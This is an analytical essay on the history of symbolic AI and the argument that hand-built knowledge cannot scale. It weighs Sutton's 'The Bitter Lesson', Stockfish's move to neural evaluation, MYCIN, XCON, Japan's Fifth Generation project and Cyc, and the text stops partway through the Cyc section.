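# Did symbolic AI's history prove that hand-built knowledge cannot scale to general intelligence?

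## The claim that hand-built knowledge cannot scale, and who disputes it

Symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs reason by applying explicit rules to explicit statements. For example, a program given the statements that a robin is a bird and that birds have feathers, along with a rule for chaining statements together, can derive that a robin has feathers. The store of statements is called a knowledge base, and the program that derives new conclusions from it is called an inference engine. Most AI researchers worked this way from the 1950s to the 1980s, and the classic form of the approach was later nicknamed GOFAI, "good old-fashioned AI". An expert system applies if-then rules, which its builders collect from human specialists, to one narrow field such as the diagnosis of blood infections.

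Hand-built knowledge is the facts, rules or structure that people write into a system, as opposed to what the system learns from data or experience. Common-sense knowledge, meaning what nearly everyone knows and rarely states (a person cannot be in two places at once), is harder to write in than textbook facts because there is no book to copy it from. A program that has the facts must still search through the ways of combining them, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially as the problem gets larger. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, means considering about one and a half million lines of play.

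A neural network begins with almost none of this. It has many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and training adjusts those strengths slightly, example after example, until the outputs improve. Nobody writes down what a cat looks like, and what the network learns about cats is spread across millions or billions of numbers, no single one of which stands for "cat". Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of units. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually with further training afterwards. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs.

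Over the past two decades, neural networks overtook older methods at recognising speech and images, at the board game Go and then at language. Many advocates of deep learning conclude from this that hand-built knowledge cannot scale to general intelligence, the ability to handle as wide a range of tasks as people can. That conclusion usually conflates three claims.

1. People cannot write down enough knowledge to produce general intelligence.
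2. Hand-built knowledge ends up hindering systems that learn.
3. Intelligence does not need explicit symbols at all.

One can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Someone might think that no team could ever type in all of common sense, and still expect a learning machine to need explicit symbols for algebra or tax law. The claims also require different evidence. The projects that tried to write down enough knowledge are evidence about whether people can do it. Testing whether hand-built knowledge hinders learning requires comparing the same system with and without it. A neural network's success shows that nobody had to write the symbols in, but not that the network operates without anything that works like symbols.

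### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Advocates of learning most often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Sutton described a cycle in which AI researchers try to build knowledge into their programs, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

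Sutton thinks the cycle repeats partly because computation keeps getting cheaper. A research project lasts a few years, and researchers plan as though the computer available to them were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the only ways to do better. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten, and a method that can use the extra computation will overtake one that can't. His other reason is that people's ideas about space, objects or symmetry reflect an endlessly complex world, so a builder who writes in such ideas will never finish. He recommends building in only the general methods that can discover this complexity.

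Sutton's essay is more careful than its reputation suggests about whether built-in knowledge hinders progress. He grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to, for three reasons. Researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, they become psychologically committed to their approach, and elaborate built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. Only the third reason is about programs rather than researchers, and Sutton asserts it without working through an example.

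Its historical examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess and Go, programs that relied on massive search, and later also on learning from self-play, beat programs built on human understanding of the game. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition between systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract and statistical models that did more computation. Sutton reports that the statistical side won. In vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but later dropped them for deep networks.

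Each of these is a single task with a clear score. The essay mentions neither expert systems nor Cyc, the project begun in 1984 to write common sense into a knowledge base by hand, although those are the cases where people tried to write down knowledge on a large scale. Its support for the claim that people cannot write down enough therefore comes from the argument about endless complexity, which is plausible but is not a historical observation. The essay gives no support for doing without symbols. Chess search applies an explicit procedure to explicit descriptions of a board, which is about as symbolic as a program can be.

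### Chess from Deep Blue to Stockfish

Chess is the easiest example for outsiders to check. A traditional chess program has two main parts. The search tries out sequences of moves, and the evaluation function scores each position where the search stops to show which side is better and by how much. Most of the human chess knowledge goes into the evaluation function.

Sutton attributes the 1997 defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue to massive, deep search. The machine's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credited a chess chip, parallel hardware and search extensions in *Deep Blue*, but also "a complex evaluation function". That function added up values for roughly 8,000 board patterns, the large majority of which the team created and tuned by hand. Design slides from the Hot Chips conference give the design philosophy as "Chip speed is secondary". The aim was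 to put every evaluation term from the chess books onto the chip, plus extra terms for every known weakness of computer players. The same slides describe 30 computers with 16 chess chips each, examining 200 million positions a second on average.

Deep Blue therefore combined enormous search with a great deal of hand-built knowledge. It used almost no learning, as Sutton also says. The attempt to make a program think about chess as people do had lost by 1997, but that approach is narrower than hand-built knowledge as a whole. Schaeffer reviewed game programs and found that modelling human thought had been much harder than expected and had generally produced poor play. Programmers had run into the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the slow work of getting expertise out of people and into code, and had settled for simpler knowledge and a faster program.

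Stockfish, a free, volunteer-developed chess program, offers a much cleaner test because its developers changed the evaluation inside one program. In August 2020, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they added a small neural network beside the existing evaluation, which experts had handcrafted from chess concepts and tuned through mass testing. Over 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63 percent, or a gain of about 93 points on chess's Elo rating scale. With longer games and more processors, the gain was 89 points.

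The gap then grew. According to a passage from the project's wiki, quoted in a Lichess forum post, the old evaluation was about 250 Elo points behind by the time the developers deleted it in August 2023. With a lead that size, the stronger side can expect to score about 81 percent. Some of the widening must reflect where the volunteers were spending their time, since few people keep improving a component that has already been surpassed. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first version without any handcrafted evaluation.

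This matches Sutton's four steps very closely, at least for the evaluation function. Years of hand-tuning made the program strong, then a learned replacement surpassed the handcrafted evaluation and kept improving. It is weaker evidence that the old knowledge hindered anything. The first networks learned from positions that the program had scored by searching with the handcrafted evaluation, so the hand-built part helped train its replacement before it stopped being useful.

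People still contribute knowledge to the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added "Threat Inputs" to its neural network, features that directly encode which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, released later that year, cut some of those as redundant and added features for pairs of pawns. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points respectively, though other changes contributed to those gains. Training sets the weights for these features, using more than 100 billion positions in the case of Stockfish 18. But people decided that the network should be given threats and pawn pairs, and people programmed the rules of chess and the search procedure. In chess, learned evaluation has beaten hand-written evaluation within a framework that remains explicit and largely hand-built.

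### Brooks against symbols, then against Sutton

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked symbolic AI for reasons unrelated to learning from data. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) called the symbol system hypothesis, the idea that intelligence operates on a system of symbols, "fundamentally flawed". Symbolic programs worked on descriptions such as "the box is under the bananas", and their designers assumed that somebody else's vision system would eventually supply them. Brooks doubted that any general-purpose description exists, since a robot that must reach the bananas needs different facts from one that must decide whether they are rotten. He argued that "the world is its own best model", so a robot should sense it directly and often instead of relying on a description.

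Brooks backed this with robots. The first, Allen, ran on three layers of simple control. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a repelling force, so the robot moved away from obstacles and people. The middle layer sent it in a random direction about every ten seconds. The top layer steered it towards distant places and corrected for movements caused by the lower layers. Allen held no symbolic description of the room. Brooks also argued from evolution: single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and expert knowledge only in the last few hundred years, which suggests that moving and reacting were the hard part and that reasoning was fairly easy once they were in place.

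Brooks himself raised an obvious objection to his argument, that things may have sped up late in evolution because symbols are so powerful. He answered that symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than his own, which was fair evidence about mobile robots in 1990 but little evidence about law or mathematics. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon (Simon was a co-author of the symbol system hypothesis) argued that systems of this kind are in fact "thoroughly symbolic" in how they work, and doubted that they would extend to complex tasks. One of the robots, Toto, did build a map of its surroundings, although the map consisted of active pieces of program instead of a stored table. It is hard to say how much of the dispute is about robots and how much is about the word "symbol".

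Brooks and his students designed the layers by hand, one behaviour at a time, and he noted in a footnote to the 1990 paper that the work had nothing to do with neural networks. His robots were hand-built systems that, on his account, did without symbolic representation, so his later reply to Sutton is less of a reversal than it looks.

Brooks replied to Sutton's March 2019 essay within a week or so. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that human design had moved rather than disappeared. Designers of image-labelling networks use convolution to build in the principle that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, assemble the training set and write the labels. Brooks gave the example of a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because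 they know that stop signs are red. To Brooks, collecting enough labelled pictures to teach the network about colour would be "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly.

That last step goes too far. Telling a network that objects may appear anywhere is a single assumption that covers every object. Sutton objects to endless tasks, such as writing down what is true of each object. His essay mentions convolution as part of how little modern vision systems build in. He and Brooks therefore agree on the facts about image networks but disagree about how much built-in knowledge those facts amount to. A reader's comment under Brooks's post offers a more useful test than either man does, which is whether built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The comment adds that it is not at all obvious how to write such knowledge.

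Brooks added that Sutton's approach would become impractical because chips were improving more slowly and training had become too expensive for universities. His complaint about who can afford training is still reasonable, but his forecast was wrong. Companies paid to train LLMs, which took far more computation than the image networks he was writing about.

### Hinton, LeCun and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep neural networks. All three reject hand-written symbolic knowledge as the way to reach general intelligence, but they disagree about how much neural networks still lack and what should be added.

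Hinton's opposition to symbolic AI is the oldest of the three men's, and his later remarks are the most sweeping. On the podcast *Machine Learning* he recalled arriving in Edinburgh as a graduate student to work on neural networks with Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who at about that time gave them up for symbolic AI after reading Terry Winograd's thesis (on a program that followed typed instructions about toy blocks). That was in 1972, and Hinton has worked on neural networks ever since. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic, collected several of the later remarks in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. Around 2018 Hinton compared work on symbols to wasting time on gasoline engines when electric ones were obviously better, and in November 2020 he told *Technology Review* that "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything." Marcus is not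 a neutral source, but the second remark appeared in print. In an undated interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton explained his view by saying that reasoning looked easy and perception hard only while researchers worked with explicit facts and rules. Large networks, which represent things as long lists of numbers, reason easily by analogy, and Hinton thinks analogy is the kind of reasoning most natural to people.

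According to Noema, LeCun dismissed Marcus's 2018 defence of hybrid systems as "mostly wrong". He told Communications of the ACM that many weaknesses blamed on deep learning belong to supervised learning, where people label each example, and would "essentially disappear" with self-supervised learning, where the network learns from raw data by predicting parts of it. He also named a technical obstacle to adding symbols. The standard training algorithm works out how a small change in each connection would alter the final error, so every module has to respond smoothly to small changes. A rule that either fires or doesn't gives the algorithm no information about which way to adjust the connections.

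Bengio has conceded the most. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, as JPT reported, he called for "System 2" deep learning, borrowing psychology's term for slow, deliberate thinking as opposed to the fast, intuitive thinking of System 1. He wanted networks that could handle cause and effect and combine familiar parts in new ways. Marcus says networks lack these abilities. When the two debated in Montreal on 23 December that year, they agreed on much of what was missing, but Marcus wanted to join symbolic machinery to the networks, while Bengio wanted the networks to acquire the abilities themselves.

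*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, July 2021) took Bengio's side in that debate. It described learning representations from data as the essence of intelligence in the brain-inspired approach. People would only design the rules by which connections change, or let those rules evolve. The article acknowledged several weaknesses, which Raggett copied to a web-standards mailing list: supervised learning needs too much labelled data, reinforcement learning needs far too many trials, networks cope worse than people when conditions change, and deep learning works best on System 1 tasks. TechTalks' *The future of deep learning, according to its pioneers* (2021) reported that the three nonetheless expected deep learning to overcome these weaknesses without help from symbolic AI, which their article presented as a research programme.

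Since then the three have disagreed more about LLMs than about symbols, and none has gone back to writing knowledge down by hand. In a lecture in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton argued that LLMs understand language in much the way people do. LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, thinks LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence and wants networks that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data. Bengio has turned mainly to AI safety.

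### Sutton's case against LLMs

People often cite "The Bitter Lesson" to justify ever larger language models, but Richard Sutton, who wrote it, disagrees with that use of it. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the point to him in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he replied that LLMs do use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". LLMs learn what people would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, which he thinks would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

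Patel objected that one could start from an LLM and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton conceded that in principle one can start with human knowledge and add the scalable method later, but said that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculated that the reason is that people get locked into the first approach. Patel also brought up the models that had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning, where a program can have a definite goal such as finding a proof, whereas the facts of the physical world have to be learned from experience.

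Sutton is using "human knowledge" in a wider sense than in the older dispute. People did not write the text on the internet to program computers, and an LLM learns from that text as data, so its knowledge is not hand-built the way an expert system's or Cyc's is. If learning from experience does overtake learning from text, that will show that one kind of learning beat another. Sutton had no doubt that in symbolic AI, general-purpose search and learning, which researchers once called "weak methods", had "just totally won" against systems that people filled with knowledge.

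Two other remarks in the interview are hard to reconcile with the slogan. Sutton said that deep networks generalise well only when researchers have fiddled with them until they do, because nothing in the training algorithm ensures it. Brooks had said something similar in 2019. Sutton also described the bitter lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. He has since founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

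Doug Lenat, who founded Cyc, disputed the claim that hand-built knowledge cannot scale. He held that common sense is large but finite, so people could write it down, and that a machine needs much of it before it can learn well. Marcus and the neurosymbolic researchers, who also dispute the claim, mostly accept that learning is indispensable but argue that reliable reasoning also requires explicit symbols, whether people write them or a network learns to produce them.

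## What expert systems, Japan's Fifth Generation project and large databases showed

### The Lighthill Report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, so it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for his opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI into three kinds of work. The first, advanced automation, had practical goals such as recognising handwriting, translating languages and proving theorems. The second was building computer models of the brain and of behaviour. The third, which lay between them, was what Lighthill called "building robots", meaning any program that mimics a human skill in a small artificial setting, such as a chessboard or a table-top of coloured blocks.

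Lighthill found some respectable results in automation and brain modelling, though fewer than people had hoped, and judged that robot-building was failing. He thought a program that could solve problems over a wide field was "as remote as ever". The report led Britain's academic establishment, including the council, to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

As a mathematician, he singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program must find the right sequence of ten steps, with ten choices at each. There are ten billion (10¹⁰) possible sequences. A computer that checks a million a second can check them all in under three hours, but with fifteen steps it would need about 32 years. A computer ten times faster could handle only one more step in the same time.

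Lighthill applied this to knowledge bases in particular. A thousand statements can form about 166 million groups of three, and two thousand can form about 1.3 billion. He objected that even a finished knowledge base might be too big to reason with, whereas Sutton's objection is that people would never finish writing one by hand.

Lighthill's report is awkward for today's critics of hand-built knowledge to cite, though, because he found that the programs that worked were those given a great deal of human knowledge about one kind of problem. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of a molecule from mass spectrometer readings. Theorem provers that relied on pure logic had failed, and programs that learned to recognise speech looked feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. General methods were doing worse in 1972, as Sutton's argument predicts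 for slow computers. Lighthill regarded the need for so much human knowledge as a setback for AI, because it meant the intelligence came from people.

John McCarthy, who invented the AI programming language Lisp, replied in a review of Lighthill's report. He pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" ordinarily meant a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics. His larger complaint was that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific purpose, the study of how problems and information are structured, regardless of the application or whether brains work the same way. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, made much the same objection in the volume that contained the report. Lighthill had also compared AI unfavourably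 with ordinary control engineering, which could already land an airliner. McCarthy answered that such landings relied on radio guidance and a clear, straight runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would take AI.

McCarthy was right that AI researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion. But this is a weak defence unless heuristics contain the explosion, and by 1973 they had done so only in narrow fields.

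### MYCIN

Expert systems looked like the answer because specialist knowledge reduces the number of choices a program has to consider. If it cuts the choices at each of ten steps from ten to two, the number of possible sequences falls from ten billion to 1,024. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book by the Stanford team that followed DENDRAL with a medical program, gives the example of opening a safe. Trying every combination is certain to work eventually, while listening for the tumblers is much quicker but may fail.

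The medical program, MYCIN, advised physicians on diagnosing serious infections and choosing drugs to treat them. One of its rules, in plain English, is that if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The inference engine worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that draw conclusions about identity. When it reached this one, it needed the stain result, the shape and the oxygen requirement. If another rule could establish one of those facts, the engine worked back through that rule in the same way. Otherwise, the program prompted the physician to enter it.

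The 0.6 is a certainty factor, roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*, it approximates

(P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)).

A physician who put the chance of *Bacteroides* at 10 percent before seeing the three findings and at 64 percent afterwards would give the rule a factor of (0.64 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.6. Two rules that support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y* combine to *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so 0.6 and 0.4 make 0.76. MYCIN dropped lines of reasoning that fell below a threshold of 0.2, to avoid bothering physicians about faint possibilities. Two rules at 0.1 each combine to 0.19, just below the threshold.

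The book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, concedes that the team's attempt to derive these numbers from probability theory was flawed. In practice, the numbers mixed how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave untreated. This mattered little because the advice hardly depended on exact values, and the experts needed only four or five grades of strength.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases that a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had chosen from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The people could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received.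 Eight outside specialists then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most raters approved, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
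| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, a difference too small to mean anything with ten cases. The test also suited MYCIN because it used written summaries, and the program could not examine a patient. Still, with a few hundred hand-written rules, MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on a task where specialists often disagreed.

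The MYCIN team planned to try the program on hospital wards but never did, and stopped work on its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978. A consultation required the physician to type 50 or 60 answers, some of which were already on other computers in the same building, and phoning a colleague was easier. These were problems with the interface, and a program that had learned from data would have had them too if it used the same interface.

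Another failure came from missing knowledge. McCarthy once deliberately told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nobody had written one connecting amniotic fluid with pregnancy. People call expert systems brittle because they can give excellent advice within their field but have nothing to fall back on just outside it.

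### XCON

The best-known commercial expert system configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its machines in thousands of combinations, and each order needed the right cables, cabinets and power supplies in the right places. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version, R1, at the end of the 1970s, with fewer than a thousand rules. Digital put it to work and renamed it XCON. At nearly every step the program's rules determined what to do next, so it seldom had to undo a choice. It therefore hardly searched at all and avoided the combinatorial explosion.

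In 1989 Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor reported in Communications of the ACM that XCON and its sister programs had grown to about 17,500 rules. They estimated that the programs saved Digital more than $40 million a year. They also reported that about 40 percent of the rules changed every year, which is some 7,000 changes, or nearly 30 each working day. A new rule could interfere with old ones in ways that were hard to foresee, so Digital eventually devised a stricter method for organising the rules.

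Much of this work arose because Digital kept launching new machines, and any configuration program, learned or hand-written, would have had to keep up. A learned system can be updated with new examples and more computation, while XCON needed people who understood both the new hardware and the old rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, thought that programming such knowledge directly in Lisp suited small knowledge bases that seldom needed changing. XCON, which McDermott wrote in a language designed for rules, had a large knowledge base that changed often, but by Digital's figures it still paid for itself.

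### The boom and the bust

Companies rushed to copy this success in the 1980s. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, some of which cut the time for a task from days to minutes. People tend to publish successes, so the survey is a better guide to what was possible than to what usually happened. Most of these systems were probably modest. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, who surveyed British business for the government's Alvey research programme, described the working projects as "relatively simple in form and scope". Many ran on ordinary personal computers.

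For *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), T. Grandon Gill traced an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue, by telephone, to find out what had happened to them. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, but it turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

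Gill found that many of the systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, developers left, companies handled the move from development to maintenance badly, or priorities shifted. Technical or economic failure did not explain their short lives. In a follow-up, *Expert Systems Usage* (1996), he linked long-term use to how a system had changed its users' work, such as whether it made the job less routine or gave them more control over their work.

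Whether a third is a poor result depends on how much ordinary business software from the mid-1980s was still running in 1992. Some of the managerial reasons are also partly technical. Losing the developers ends a project mainly when the knowledge is hard for anyone else to maintain. The MYCIN team, working with its own experts, called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck. Its attempts to let physicians enter rules without a programmer's help were largely unsuccessful, and it had no tool for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts. The best solution it found was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the knowledge base consistent. If that person leaves, the loss will appear in a survey as a staffing problem, even though it matters because the knowledge base is hard to maintain.

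Other parts of the bust had little to do with knowledge. Several companies had built expensive computers designed to run Lisp, and lost their market when general-purpose workstations became fast enough to do the same work more cheaply. Expert Systems Strategies, an industry newsletter, reported in its review of 1989 that the Lisp machine, language and most tool vendors had been through three tough years. IBM, Digital and Sun, which sold conventional hardware to the companies that used expert systems, were doing well and expected more such sales. The suppliers' collapse therefore makes the decline in use look larger than it was. Hand-written rules still run in tax software, insurance claims processing and the alerts that warn hospital doctors about dangerous drug combinations, although hardly anyone now calls them AI.

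### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 and created an institute, ICOT, to run it under Kazuhiro Fuchi. The name referred to the four earlier generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to very large integrated circuits. The government spent about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million, on the project over ten years. The early plans included machines that would converse in ordinary language, translate and give expert advice. These plans alarmed other governments. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and the United States increased its own funding for AI and advanced computing.

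ICOT bet on logic programming. In a language such as Prolog, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by looking for a proof. Since many branches of a proof can run at once, ICOT's engineers hoped that hundreds of processors working in parallel would make logic programs fast enough for ambitious AI. They aimed for between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one application of a rule.

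By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and a parallel logic language called KL1. The machines' performance reached the lower end of the target range. Researchers wrote demonstration programs for legal reasoning, circuit design and protein analysis, and one of ICOT's theorem provers settled some open questions in algebra. The project did not produce anything resembling the conversational machine, and industry did not take up the hardware because ordinary processors had improved so quickly that specialised ones offered little advantage. The ministry gave the software away.

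The designers had also given up automatic search to make logic run well in parallel. Prolog goes back and tries another rule when one fails, but KL1 commits to the rule it has chosen, so programmers who wanted a search had to write it themselves. KL1 was good for controlling many processors, but it was further from the original idea of stating facts and leaving the reasoning to the machine.

The Fifth Generation project was a failure of specialised hardware and a disappointment for logic programming as the basis of computing. People often cite it as the great failure of symbolic AI, but it is much weaker evidence about hand-built knowledge, because ICOT put most of its effort into machines and languages and comparatively little into filling a knowledge base. A faster inference engine can't make up for facts that nobody has entered, and Lighthill's argument implies that a tenfold increase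 in speed doesn't help much when the search grows combinatorially.

### Databases that grew and lasted

Some collections of explicit knowledge kept growing. WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller started at Princeton in 1985, groups English words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms and links them by relations such as "is a kind of". Lexicographers wrote it by hand, and volunteers continue it as Open English WordNet. In its most famous use, its nouns supplied the categories for ImageNet, the picture collection on which deep neural networks made their breakthrough in computer vision in 2012.

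SNOMED CT is a clinical vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts, which hospitals in dozens of countries use to code diagnoses and procedures in patient records. Specialists write and review the entries. It also comes closest to the old ideal of a knowledge base with an inference engine. If its editors define viral pneumonia as pneumonia caused by a virus, for example, a program can work out that it belongs under infectious lung disease. Reasoning over so many definitions is practical because the designers restricted what editors can state. The logic leaves out general uses of "not" and "or", among other things, which avoids the combinatorial explosion and lets the time needed to sort the concepts grow manageably with their number.

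Wikidata, the free database that the Wikimedia movement launched in 2012, is far larger and much less strict. It has well over 110 million items, each with statements such as "Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw". Volunteers write some of them, but automated accounts make a large share of the edits, often by importing existing catalogues. Wikipedia uses it for the fact boxes beside its articles, and search engines and voice assistants also use it. Google's Knowledge Graph, also from 2012, supplies the panels of facts beside search results. In 2020 Google said it held 500 billion facts about five billion people, places and things. Google gathers these facts from public sources, licensed data and the web, and most were not typed in by hand.

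These databases refute the crude claim that hand-built knowledge is always discarded. They are weaker evidence against the bitter lesson, which is about how programs solve problems. Wikidata stores answers and relies on other software, increasingly neural networks, to interpret the questions. The databases' size is also misleading. Most entries in the two largest collections record particulars, such as birthplaces and populations, that somebody had already written down. Everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a dropped glass will probably break, is harder to find in a catalogue and harder to state without exceptions. The collections also grew so large partly because programs took over the copying, so their size is weak evidence of how much people could write unaided. Where people still write and check each entry, as in SNOMED CT, the total is in the hundreds of thousands and the entries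 cover a single profession.

### The method and its circumstances

Expert systems declined while computing prices were collapsing, their suppliers were selling the wrong machines, and investors were recovering from forecasts that had been ten times too high. The Fifth Generation project changed its hardware, programming language and organisation of research all at once. With so many changes, we can't tell from the decline alone which part was at fault. Stockfish's change of evaluation function is a cleaner test than either case.

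Treating a slump as proof that a method cannot scale would also have wrongly ruled out neural networks. Funders and researchers largely abandoned them around 1970 and lost interest again in the 1990s, when computers and datasets were smaller than the networks needed.

Observations made inside a single system are less affected by this problem. MYCIN's ratings show that hand-written rules could match specialists in a narrow field, whatever happened to the market afterwards. XCON's figures show that a company could profit from thousands of rules while rewriting two-fifths of them every year. XCON's figures also give a reason to doubt that the approach extends to everything people know, since the work of revising rules grows with their number and with how often the facts change. They don't settle the question, because neither project attempted anything so broad. The builders of both systems deliberately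 chose narrow fields and left out everyday knowledge, including what MYCIN would have needed to flag a mention of amniotic fluid in a male patient's record.

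## The Cyc project's forty-year attempt to write down common sense

Doug Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to supply the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He liked to tell a story about describing his rusty car to a medical program. The program diagnosed measles from the reddish spots because nobody had programmed in the fact that cars don't catch diseases.

His other reason came from his own learning programs. AM, his 1976 thesis project, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers but eventually stopped finding worthwhile ideas. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a space-fleet design tournament in 1981 and 1982, but it eventually stopped finding worthwhile ideas too. Lenat concluded that learning happens only at the edge of what a learner already knows, so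 a machine needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much more.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed to write down, within about a decade, the common-sense knowledge that an encyclopedia takes for granted. They worked at MCC, a consortium that American technology companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. One of their examples was a pair of sentences, "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader has to realise that Wellington was still alive and heard the news, and it helps to know that people follow news of their famous enemies. Lenat expected that once Cyc contained enough of this knowledge, it would read ordinary text and add the rest itself, an approach he called priming the pump.

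### Lenat's forecasts

In 1985, the Cyc team planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 short articles, which they estimated would take roughly 150 person-years. Each article required dozens of new common-sense entries at the time, but they guessed that this would eventually fall to one new entry for every ten articles. Participants at a 1983 Stanford meeting had estimated that a project of this kind would take much more work, between 1,000 and 3,000 person-years.

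A decade later, Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported about a million hand-written axioms. He also gave a million as the critical mass for learning by reading, which he had expected to begin in the mid-1990s. It didn't begin then, though he wrote that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long critical history of the project, collects his later forecasts. In 2001 Lenat expected internet volunteers to help bring Cyc to 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knows. He expected that by 2011 it would have learned everything humanity knows and would start doing experiments to find out more.

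Cyc had about 15 million rules when Lenat said it was ready for the real world in WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). By the early 2020s it had about 30 million assertions, and people still checked each new one by hand. The project had by then used about 2,000 person-years of labour, in the middle of the Stanford estimate, but had not produced a machine that could learn by reading.

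### How Cyc works out that a parent is smiling

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), published a month before Lenat died, explains Cyc's reasoning using the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

Someone first has to express the situation in logic. There is a person *p* with a daughter *d*, *p* sees an event in which *d* walks, and there is no earlier event in which *d* walked. Cyc can then draw on six rules:

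1. People love their children.
2. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
4. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. If you see an event, you know who did what.
6. A person's daughter is one of their children.

The first rule in logical notation is

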